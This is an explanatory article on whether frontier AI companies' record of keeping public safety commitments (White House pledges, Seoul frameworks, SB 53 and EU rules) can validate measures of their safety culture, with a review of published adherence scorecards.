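# Adherence to Public Safety Commitments as a Test of Safety Culture at Frontier AI Developers

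## Safety culture, public commitments and what counts as adherence

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have published safety promises, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or holding it back if its safeguards fall short. Such a promise is a public safety commitment when it names something specific the developer will or will not do. Adherence means keeping the commitment as worded and on time, judged from evidence. Developers have kept some of these promises and delayed, rewritten or broken others. That public record may also reveal a company's safety culture, which outsiders cannot see directly.

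### Safety culture and its measures

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident, and other writers adopted it before anyone had fixed its meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work there, which ensures that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It consists of a structure that managers build, with resources, clear responsibilities and audits, and the way staff respond to that structure. The group stressed the response of staff because people can follow good procedures without thinking about what might go wrong.

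The same group expected the operator of a nuclear plant to declare a policy that puts safety above production and project schedules when they conflict. At an AI developer, safety may conflict with a launch date or with a product team's demand for the same computing power. For judging commitments, safety culture is the shared values and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other aims. Observers learn little about that culture when the safe course is also the profitable one.

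Nobody can observe values directly, but the 1991 group reasoned that attitudes leave tangible traces, which assessors should use to test the underlying attitudes. It also foresaw that any organisation shown a list of good practices would say it already follows them. A later IAEA guide to self-assessment compares culture to an iceberg, with behaviour, words and objects above the water and the assumptions that produce them below. The guide adds that any large group contains subcultures, so a single score for a whole company can hide a careful safety team inside a careless firm, or the reverse.

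A culture measure is an instrument meant to gauge safety culture. Surveys ask staff how far they agree with statements such as "my manager would delay a launch if testing were unfinished". They reach everyone cheaply and produce numbers that can be compared across teams and years, but they capture only what employees are willing to write down. Interviews and focus groups let an assessor ask for the details behind an answer, such as who objected to the last launch and what happened next. They take skill, and the IAEA guide advises organisations new to such work to bring in outside help. Behavioural indicators record what people do, such as whether managers attend safety reviews or how a team investigates its own mistakes. Caroline Pike, who advises national experts at the IAEA, recommends having a set of these indicators because culture often affects behaviour without people noticing. Nuclear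 inspectors combine all three methods. The US regulator, the NRC, has its assessors hold interviews and focus groups, conduct structured observations of selected work, and read documents such as earlier root-cause investigations.

### The need for a criterion

A measure can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers check for this by comparing the measure with a criterion, a separately observed outcome that a valid measure should predict. For example, a company that sells an aptitude test for drivers can compare the scores with the drivers' later accidents. If a behavioural indicator already counts whether a developer published its test results on time, on-time publication cannot also serve as the criterion, because the indicator would be checked against part of itself.

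Catastrophes are too rare for their absence to show which companies have a better safety culture. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues note in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. A plant that just meets this standard has a 99.9% chance of going a decade without core damage, and a plant ten times as dangerous has a 99% chance, so their records over that decade would almost always look the same. The corresponding rates for AI developers are unknown and may be much higher, but even a developer with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

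A clean record can also mislead. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals in the boosters on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that the survival of those flights did not guarantee the safety of the next one as long as engineers did not fully understand the damage. A criterion that can be applied only after a disaster also comes too late to be of much use.

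Near misses would be a better test of safety culture if outsiders could see them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law exempts these reports from public-records requests (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to tell from them which company had which incident.

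Public commitments avoid these difficulties. Developers make many of them, most fall due within months or a few years, and each belongs to a named company. It is harder to say whether they are a good criterion, because a company may keep or break a commitment for reasons unrelated to its culture. Any such reason is a confound, a factor that affects the adherence record and that an observer can mistake for culture.

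### What developers have promised

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first joint commitments, which were voluntary, at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. More companies joined later. Several of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a less powerful model without a public report and still keep its commitments.

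In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that each developer write down in advance what it would do as its models became dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. These published policies, called safety frameworks, link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

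In most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. It promises to test its models for that ability at set times. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must tighten security around the weights and add safeguards against misuse, and in the stricter frameworks it must stop until those protections are ready. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included deployment safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

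The frameworks differ in wording, which affects what anyone can later check. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR read, ruled out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but "sufficiently" is open to dispute. xAI's described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which makes it very hard to violate. All twelve frameworks also provided for their own amendment, so it would be wrong to count every rewrite as a breach.

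A system card, which Google and some others call a model card, reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Publishing these cards is a practice more than a single pledge. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the White House commitments of that July, which included a promise of public reporting that gave other companies a reason to do the same. Publishing a card may itself be a commitment, with a date that anyone can check against the model's release. The card also contains most of the evidence about other commitments, such as whether the developer ran the tests its framework requires, so several of them become harder to judge when a card is late or missing.

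### What the law has made binding

Legislators have turned some of these commitments into legal duties. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Alston & Bird, applies most of its requirements to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it, and a system card satisfies this requirement. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains nearly the same duties, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. It does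 not take effect until 1 January 2027, though EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories use it to meet their binding obligations under the EU AI Act. They undertake, among other things, to define measurable tiers of risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta declined to sign. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Fines run to €15 million or 3% of worldwide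 turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The White House and Seoul pledges are themselves still voluntary. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the field was voluntary too. The two state laws require a company to describe its approach and follow it, but they do not set thresholds or define when a developer must stop, so the duty is only as strict as the framework the company writes. This complicates the adherence record from 2026 onwards, because a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks Californian law, and one that follows it may be doing so out of conviction or on its lawyers' advice. Unlike the European fines, the $1 million penalty is probably a weak incentive, since it is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

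### Seven outcomes

A promise can have more outcomes than "kept" or "broken". The table shows this with an invented developer, Corvane, which promises in January to publish a system card, including the results of its biological-weapons tests, on the day it releases any new model. It releases a model in June.

| Outcome | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what the words required, on time | The card appears on release day with the test results |
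| Late | The developer did all of it after the due date | The complete card appears three weeks after release |
| Kept in part | The developer did some of it and left the rest undone | The card appears on release day without the biological results |
| Revised before it fell due | The developer changed the promise publicly before the due date | In April Corvane changes "on the day" to "within 30 days", and publishes on day 20 |
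| Broken | The developer did not do it, or did what it had promised not to do | A year passes, a newer model replaces this one, and no card appears |
| Disputed | Informed people disagree over what the words required | Corvane publishes no card and calls the release a minor update; outside researchers call it a new model |
| Impossible to judge from outside | The deciding facts are not public | Corvane also promised to repeat the tests every three months on models it uses only in-house, and publishes nothing about them |

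A lapse is a commitment that the developer kept late, kept in part or broke. A revision is not a lapse and needs its own entry, with a note of whether the new wording is stricter or weaker. A revision prevents a lapse only if it comes before the developer misses the original commitment. If Corvane had changed its promise in July, after releasing the model without a card, the June lapse would still count. California's rule on changes leaves a gap, because a developer has up to 30 days to publish a modified framework, and during that time the public may be holding it to a text it has already replaced.

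Assessors also need a rule for when a late commitment counts as broken, because otherwise any unmet commitment could be described as late. A workable rule is to record the number of days late, and to count the commitment as broken once the developer abandons it or once fulfilling it would no longer serve its purpose. For example, a system card published after a model is no longer available can't help anyone decide whether to use it.

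The two sides in a dispute usually agree on what happened but disagree about what the commitment meant, so a closer reading of the text may settle the dispute. When the facts are held inside the company, the developer, an auditor or an employee must disclose them before outsiders can judge whether the commitment was kept. Without that disclosure, it would be a mistake to record the commitment as broken, or to record it as kept because nobody has shown otherwise.

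The choice of categories can greatly change a company's result. Suppose Corvane has made twenty commitments. It kept nine, was late with two, kept one in part and broke one. It revised three in time, one is in dispute, and outsiders cannot judge the last three. Corvane kept 69% of the thirteen with a clear verdict. The figure falls to 56% if revisions count against it, and to 45% if everything short of "kept" does.

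## Why kept promises might reveal a company's culture

An AI developer usually makes a safety commitment long before it has to act on it. Suppose a company announces in January that it will not release its next model until an outside team has finished testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The announcement delays nothing, because the model does not exist yet, and it pleases regulators, customers and safety-minded recruits. By September the model is ready, the testers want three more weeks, and a rival has just launched. Keeping the promise now means giving up three weeks of revenue. The company's decision-makers must choose between finishing the tests and releasing sooner, and outsiders can see which they put first.

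A single decision to keep or break a commitment may reflect unusual circumstances or the influence of one executive. If the company makes the same choice across many commitments and several years, a likely explanation is its habits, which are a large part of safety culture. This argument applies only to commitments that require the company to give something up when they fall due.

There is good evidence that statements of values reveal little when they are easy to make. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2014) found that 85% of S&P 500 companies describe their culture on their websites, and 70% mention integrity or respect. How often and how prominently a company advertised such values had no significant correlation with its performance, possibly because anyone can claim them. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reported that advertised values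 were also uncorrelated with those held by employees, or even by managers. But when the same economists used surveys in which employees rated their own managers' integrity, companies with higher ratings were more productive and more profitable. This was only a correlation, and the outcomes did not concern safety, but the employees had seen what their managers did as well as what they wrote.

### Words and deeds

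In 1974, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished a person's espoused theory from their theory-in-use. According to the reference article *Chris Argyris*, the espoused theory is the account people give when asked how they would act, and the theory-in-use is what governs their actions. The two can differ without any lying, because people are often unaware of their theory-in-use. A head of product may sincerely say that she would delay a launch for safety, then decide against a delay the first time she faces the choice.

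Researchers on workplace safety study a close relative of safety culture called safety climate. It consists of employees' shared perceptions of how much safety counts in practice at their organisation. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that workers form these perceptions from the policies managers carry out, which may differ from the ones they announce. Zohar (2016) gives the example of workers looking at whether the company rewarded a colleague for meeting a deadline even though he had broken some safety rules.

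According to Zohar and Luria, a single procedure or decision cannot show which of two competing aims has priority, so workers look for a pattern. They cite their 2004 study of army units, which examined how leaders decided when safety conflicted with the mission. The share of decisions that favoured safety predicted how high a priority soldiers thought safety was, and the consistency of the decisions predicted how much soldiers agreed with one another. A company's record of keeping its safety commitments is a similar tally, provided it covers commitments that conflicted with something else the company wanted. Adherence may also influence culture, since staff who see executives break a safety promise learn how much safety counts. A researcher who wants to know whether culture predicts adherence therefore has to measure culture before the company keeps or breaks its commitments.

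*Behavioral Integrity* (Simons, 2002) defines behavioral integrity as the perceived match between a manager's words and deeds, and pays particular attention to promise keeping. *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care* (Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this match matters for safety by surveying 658 nurses at four US hospitals three times, six months apart. Nurses who thought their head nurse practised what he or she preached about safety later took fewer shortcuts around safety procedures and felt freer to speak up. Both were associated with fewer and less severe injuries at the next survey. The direct link was weak, with a correlation of −0.19 between the first integrity rating and the number of injuries a year later, and the nurses supplied both figures themselves. An earlier study by Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues, *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of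 safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, found a similar pattern across 54 nursing teams. Teams whose head nurse showed more integrity on safety gave safety a higher priority and were more open about mistakes.

These results make it plausible that keeping safety promises goes together with a good safety culture. But a nurse sees the head nurse every working day, while the public sees an AI developer's promises fall due only a few times a year. Integrity is also compatible with low standards, since a manager who says that speed comes first and acts accordingly has matched words to deeds. Halbesleben and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only consistency with high safety values. A record of kept promises doesn't account for how demanding the promises were, so a developer that promises very little can have a perfect record.

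### Policies for show

In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a reason to expect gaps between policy and practice. Organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. When the rules interfere with the work, organisations separate what they do from what the rules require, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Organisations do this by making goals vague, reducing inspection to a formality and not collecting data on results. For example, hospitals promise to treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

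Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't readily judge the output, as in AI safety, where nobody can directly measure how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could publish a safety framework, appoint a committee to oversee it and carry on as before. Such a company would probably keep the commitments that anyone can check on its website and neglect those about its internal work. A record built mostly from published documents would then make the company look better than it is.

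*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that demands for accountability and transparency increasingly press organisations to bring practice into line with policy. California's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks is pressure of this kind. But an organisation can also close the gap between policy and practice by promising less. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) studied community policing at US law enforcement agencies. Agencies that practised it more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced many competing pressures and needed flexibility. An AI developer may likewise take safety measures it has never promised, and its adherence record will not include them.

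### Deficiency and contamination

In personnel testing, a criterion can fail through deficiency or contamination. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on how the US military checks its aptitude tests, describes deficiency as leaving out important parts of what the criterion should represent. Contamination means that irrelevant factors affect the criterion. The military had long checked its tests against grades in training. Those grades were deficient if they left out handling equipment, and contaminated if they depended more on verbal ability than the job did.

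Adherence to public commitments is an incomplete measure of safety culture because much of that culture never becomes a public promise. Companies rarely make public commitments about how managers treat an engineer who objects to a launch, or how a team investigates its own mistakes. A company-wide record also misses the subcultures within a company, which matter because Zohar and Luria found that the climate of the whole organisation affected workers' safety behaviour only through the climate of their own group. Groups within one company differed because supervisors applied the same rules differently.

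Even when a developer has made a promise, the public may have too little information to tell whether it was kept. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the company softened a negative finding. They want independent auditors to check developers against their own safety policies, using internal records and staff interviews, and to reassess safety culture periodically. Such audits would reduce this lack of information, provided the auditors judged culture and adherence separately.

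Contamination comes from confounds, such as a company's budget, its lawyers and its rivals. Texas Wesleyan University's *Evaluating Criterion* divides contamination into random error and systematic bias. Random error, such as an assessor misreading a release date, mostly makes a real link harder to detect, while systematic bias can create a false one. The National Research Council considers contamination most serious when the irrelevant factor is related to the measure under test. For example, a rich developer may be able to afford both a training programme that raises its survey scores and a large documentation team that publishes every system card on time. Its scores would then seem to predict adherence even if culture had no effect.

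A good measure of safety culture can look bad if the adherence record leaves out what the measure covers. For example, a survey that mainly covers how freely staff speak up may fail the test if the record has no commitments about speaking up.

### A model of adherence

A simple model helps separate culture from the other influences. It builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that people reveal how much they care about something by how much difficulty they will accept for it. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) develops this idea into a way of measuring attitudes. Many people recycle glass, fewer cycle to work, and fewer still give up owning a car, so someone who gives up a car probably cares more about the environment than someone who only recycles. In this model, the chance that a person does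 something depends on the strength of the attitude minus the difficulty of the act.

The same reasoning can apply to a company and its commitments, with a few more terms:

log-odds of keeping a commitment = baseline + staff culture + leadership priority − difficulty − competitive pressure + legal force + public visibility

The odds are the chance that the company keeps the commitment divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. This scale keeps every chance between 0 and 100%, and an extra point changes the chance most when it is near 50%.

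The table gives each term a value, in points of log-odds, for two invented developers, Velmar and Oslin. The baseline is zero for both.

| Term | Meaning | Velmar | Oslin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff culture | How much weight staff habitually give safety when it conflicts with other aims | +1 | +1 |
| Leadership priority | How far the executives who take the final decision put safety first | +1 | +1 |
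| Difficulty | The time, money and technical work that keeping the commitment takes | −0.5 | −2 |
| Competitive pressure | What the company expects to lose to rivals by keeping it | −0.5 | −1 |
| Legal force | The penalties for breaking it | 0 | 0 |
| Public visibility | How easily outsiders would notice a lapse | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of keeping it | | 88% | 50% |

If each company has twenty such commitments, Velmar will keep about 18 and Oslin about 10, although their cultures are identical, because Oslin made harder promises in a tougher market. If Oslin's culture were better than Velmar's, at +2, its chance of keeping each commitment would rise to 73%, or about 15 out of twenty, which is still fewer than Velmar keeps. Oslin does better only when both companies face the same commitment under the same pressure. With difficulty and pressure both set at 1, Oslin has an 88%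 chance of keeping the commitment and Velmar has a 73% chance.

The model also implies that easy commitments reveal little about a company's culture. If two companies differ only by one point of culture, both will keep nearly all of twenty easy commitments, where the weaker company's total is 4. On twenty harder ones, where its total is 0, the weaker company will keep about 10 and the stronger about 15. Even then, if outcomes are independent, the weaker company would match or beat the stronger by chance about one time in twelve. Strong legal penalties make companies more likely to keep hard commitments whatever their culture, so a law that improves adherence may also make adherence less informative about culture.

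These values are invented, and researchers would have to estimate the real ones from data, including how much the log-odds of adherence rise with a higher survey score. If the log-odds don't change, the survey doesn't predict adherence. Researchers would also have to check the model's assumption, taken from Kaiser and Wilson, that acts fall in roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. This may not hold for AI developers, because a company with a large testing team may find prompt tests easy and a delayed launch hard, while a small laboratory may find the reverse.

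### Whether culture produces anything

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues object to treating safety culture as a component that a company can install to get a predictable reduction in risk. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but somebody still has to carry them out. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organisation has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Before the loss of Challenger, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their warnings. An AI developer could likewise release a model early even if hundreds of its employees objected.

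This objection is sound against the claim that a good culture guarantees kept promises, but a criterion doesn't require that guarantee. A culture measure passes the test if companies that score higher keep more of their comparable commitments, whatever the mechanism, just as an aptitude test for drivers can be useful without itself preventing accidents. Kaiser and Wilson demonstrated this kind of prediction with survey data from the 1984 US presidential election. They measured attitudes from 44 opinions and feelings about the two candidates, excluding voting itself. Using this measure, they correctly identified how people said they had voted in 88% of cases, compared with 58% without it.

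Kroll and colleagues also argue that permission to raise a concern prevents nothing unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive and does not reopen the argument each time. A public commitment with a clear threshold is such an agreement, which is a reason to take commitments seriously. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" wording is vaguer, so staff would still have to settle most of the argument in launch week.

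Their objection exposes a weakness in the model, which adds staff culture and leadership priority as if they worked independently. If staff concerns matter only where executives are willing to act on them, the model needs an interaction term. A predictive link also would not show that improving a company's culture would make it keep more promises. The National Research Council holds that the value of any such study depends first on the criterion, the outcome being predicted, and only second on the strength of the correlation. A survey that predicted perfectly which developers publish their system cards on time would be of little use if those developers were just as willing as the others to release a dangerous model.

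## Scorecards that compare companies with their promises

To check a measure of safety culture against kept promises, a researcher needs a record of which promises many companies have kept. Several groups have published scorecards, but some of these grade how much a company has promised or how safely it behaves in general, which doesn't show whether it kept its promises. The most detailed attempt to score adherence covers the commitments that companies made to the White House.

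### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. Eight companies had joined the first seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Many of the eight commitments are broad, so the researchers used the original wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores across the sixteen companies. For example, the promise of red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, became three indicators: whether a company does it internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the commitment names.

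The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, blog posts and usage policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the four researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and all four discussed any disagreements.

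OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%. The mean was 53.3%, or 256 of the 480 points. The abstract of the longer version gives 52%, and Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract of the conference version, but the item scores work out to 53.3%.

The six highest scorers are the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself earned them two points, or 7% of the total, because Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a way of sharing information with other companies. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. It could be culture, or it could be money, since these companies are also among the richest on the list.

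Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, the scores partly reflect what these companies would have done without promising anything. For instance, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but this also advertises the models, so that indicator cannot show whether a company will give something up for safety.

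### What a pass or a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public document showing that the company had met it. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, did the work without saying so, or published too few details. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. IBM, which sells security services to clients, scored zero on protecting model weights because it does not clearly disclose whether it follows the same practices when it trains its own models.

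Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company can stay silent about the other seven without breaking its word. It may also have good reason to, since a full description of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Many of the 224 zeros should be classed as "impossible to judge from outside". A company's score is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many promises it kept.

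Some of the passes are just as uninformative. Half of the companies had no models that generate audio or images, so they automatically passed all four indicators on watermarking, the marking of AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Anthropic was one of them. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%, and OpenAI's lead over it would grow from about three percentage points to six. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, also automatically passed all three indicators on model-weight security because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, which brought its automatic points to seven out of fourteen.

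The scoring of Palantir also explains a discrepancy in the paper's best-known result. Both versions give the average score for model-weight security as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The item scores show eleven passes out of a possible 48, which is 22.9%. Excluding Palantir's three automatic passes leaves eight, which is 17%. The abstracts also say that eleven companies, including Palantir, received 0%, but the item scores show ten. The figure to quote is 22.9%, because it matches the published scores and the overall mean of 53.3%. However, it overstates the industry's performance, since the other fifteen companies average 18%.

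Wang and colleagues were also lenient where a commitment was vague. They thought nobody could say with confidence what a commitment to "protecting children" requires of an AI company, so they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard. They gave Meta the point because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

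A yes-or-no score can hide how weakly a company keeps a promise, as with bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, yet Wang and colleagues gave all three the point for including AI systems in their bounties. They also gave OpenAI full marks, though Stein-Perlman had said its programme excluded problems with its models altogether. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments. Stein-Perlman also said the promise was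 so loosely worded that a bounty with many exclusions arguably satisfied it.

### How far two scorers agree

The two scorers gave the same initial score on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who tossed coins would agree on about half of the items. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

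kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the final scores, 53.3% of the items were marked as met, so it is reasonable to assume that each scorer marked about half as met. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51. That is moderate agreement on the usual scale, where "moderate" covers 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" begins at 0.61.

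The scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven of the 30 for each company. If neither scorer was consistently stricter, most of these disagreements would cancel out, and their totals for a company would typically differ by two or three points, or 7 to 10 percentage points. Only 10 percentage points separate OpenAI in first place from Microsoft in fourth, so the order of the leading companies means little. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by scoring error.

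The discussion among all four researchers probably made the final scores more reliable than either scorer's alone, but how much more won't be known until a second team repeats the scoring. Even with perfect scores, a modest link between culture and adherence would be hard to detect with only sixteen companies.

Wang and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments and to how much detail each company published. Training the scorers better would not fix either problem. A promise to do one specific thing by a fixed date should produce fewer disagreements.

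### The promise to publish a framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitment promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its *Seoul Commitment Tracker*. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

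These grades combine adherence with the content of the promises. Publishing a framework by 10 February was a matter of adherence, but the Midas Project also criticised the published frameworks, and found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta met the deadline but failed because of what its framework contained. Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", which leaves room to argue that it had committed itself to very little. A researcher would need to record the date and the quality separately to distinguish a company that published a weak framework on time from one that published nothing.

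In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the 16 original Seoul signatories, so 63% of the signatories had published a framework. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026.

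Two people checking whether a company had published would probably agree on nearly every company, so publication is a far more reliable item than "protecting children". But this single item only separates the companies into two groups, so it can't rank the ten that published.

### Scoring the text of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the contents of twelve companies' published frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, derived 65 weighted criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with quotations and reasons.

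Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some of the low scores may be due to the standard, since older industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices.

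None of these figures measures adherence. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promises, and Cohere could score 8% even if it kept every promise it made. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. They also looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. Their scores come close to measuring ambition, so a researcher could use them to adjust adherence records for how much each company promised.

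The study does show that the vague wording in OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks is typical. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. This biases any record of adherence against companies that make exact promises, because assessors can most easily tell when those are broken and can never clearly show that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause.

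### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the scorecards. The Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in each domain. They judged against an absolute standard, so every company could have passed or failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

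| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
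| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Most of these grades describe general safety practice, such as how a company's models perform on safety benchmarks, how it protects users' privacy, whether it works with the military and how it treats whistleblowers. Only a few indicators concern public commitments, including the Seoul commitments and reporting under a G7 code of conduct and the EU's Code of Practice. Companies are also assessed on whether they answered the institute's own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, although declining to endorse a statement does not break a promise.

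Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led its coverage of the Index with the finding that leading companies had weakened their earlier pledges to pause. That finding is a judgement about revisions to commitments, and the overall grades are not a count of pledges kept and broken.

The experts also concluded that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This is a good reason not to assume that a company is safe because it has promised to be, but it doesn't show whether companies that keep their promises are safer than those that break them. A company that opposes a safety law, for instance, may reveal its priorities without breaking any commitment.

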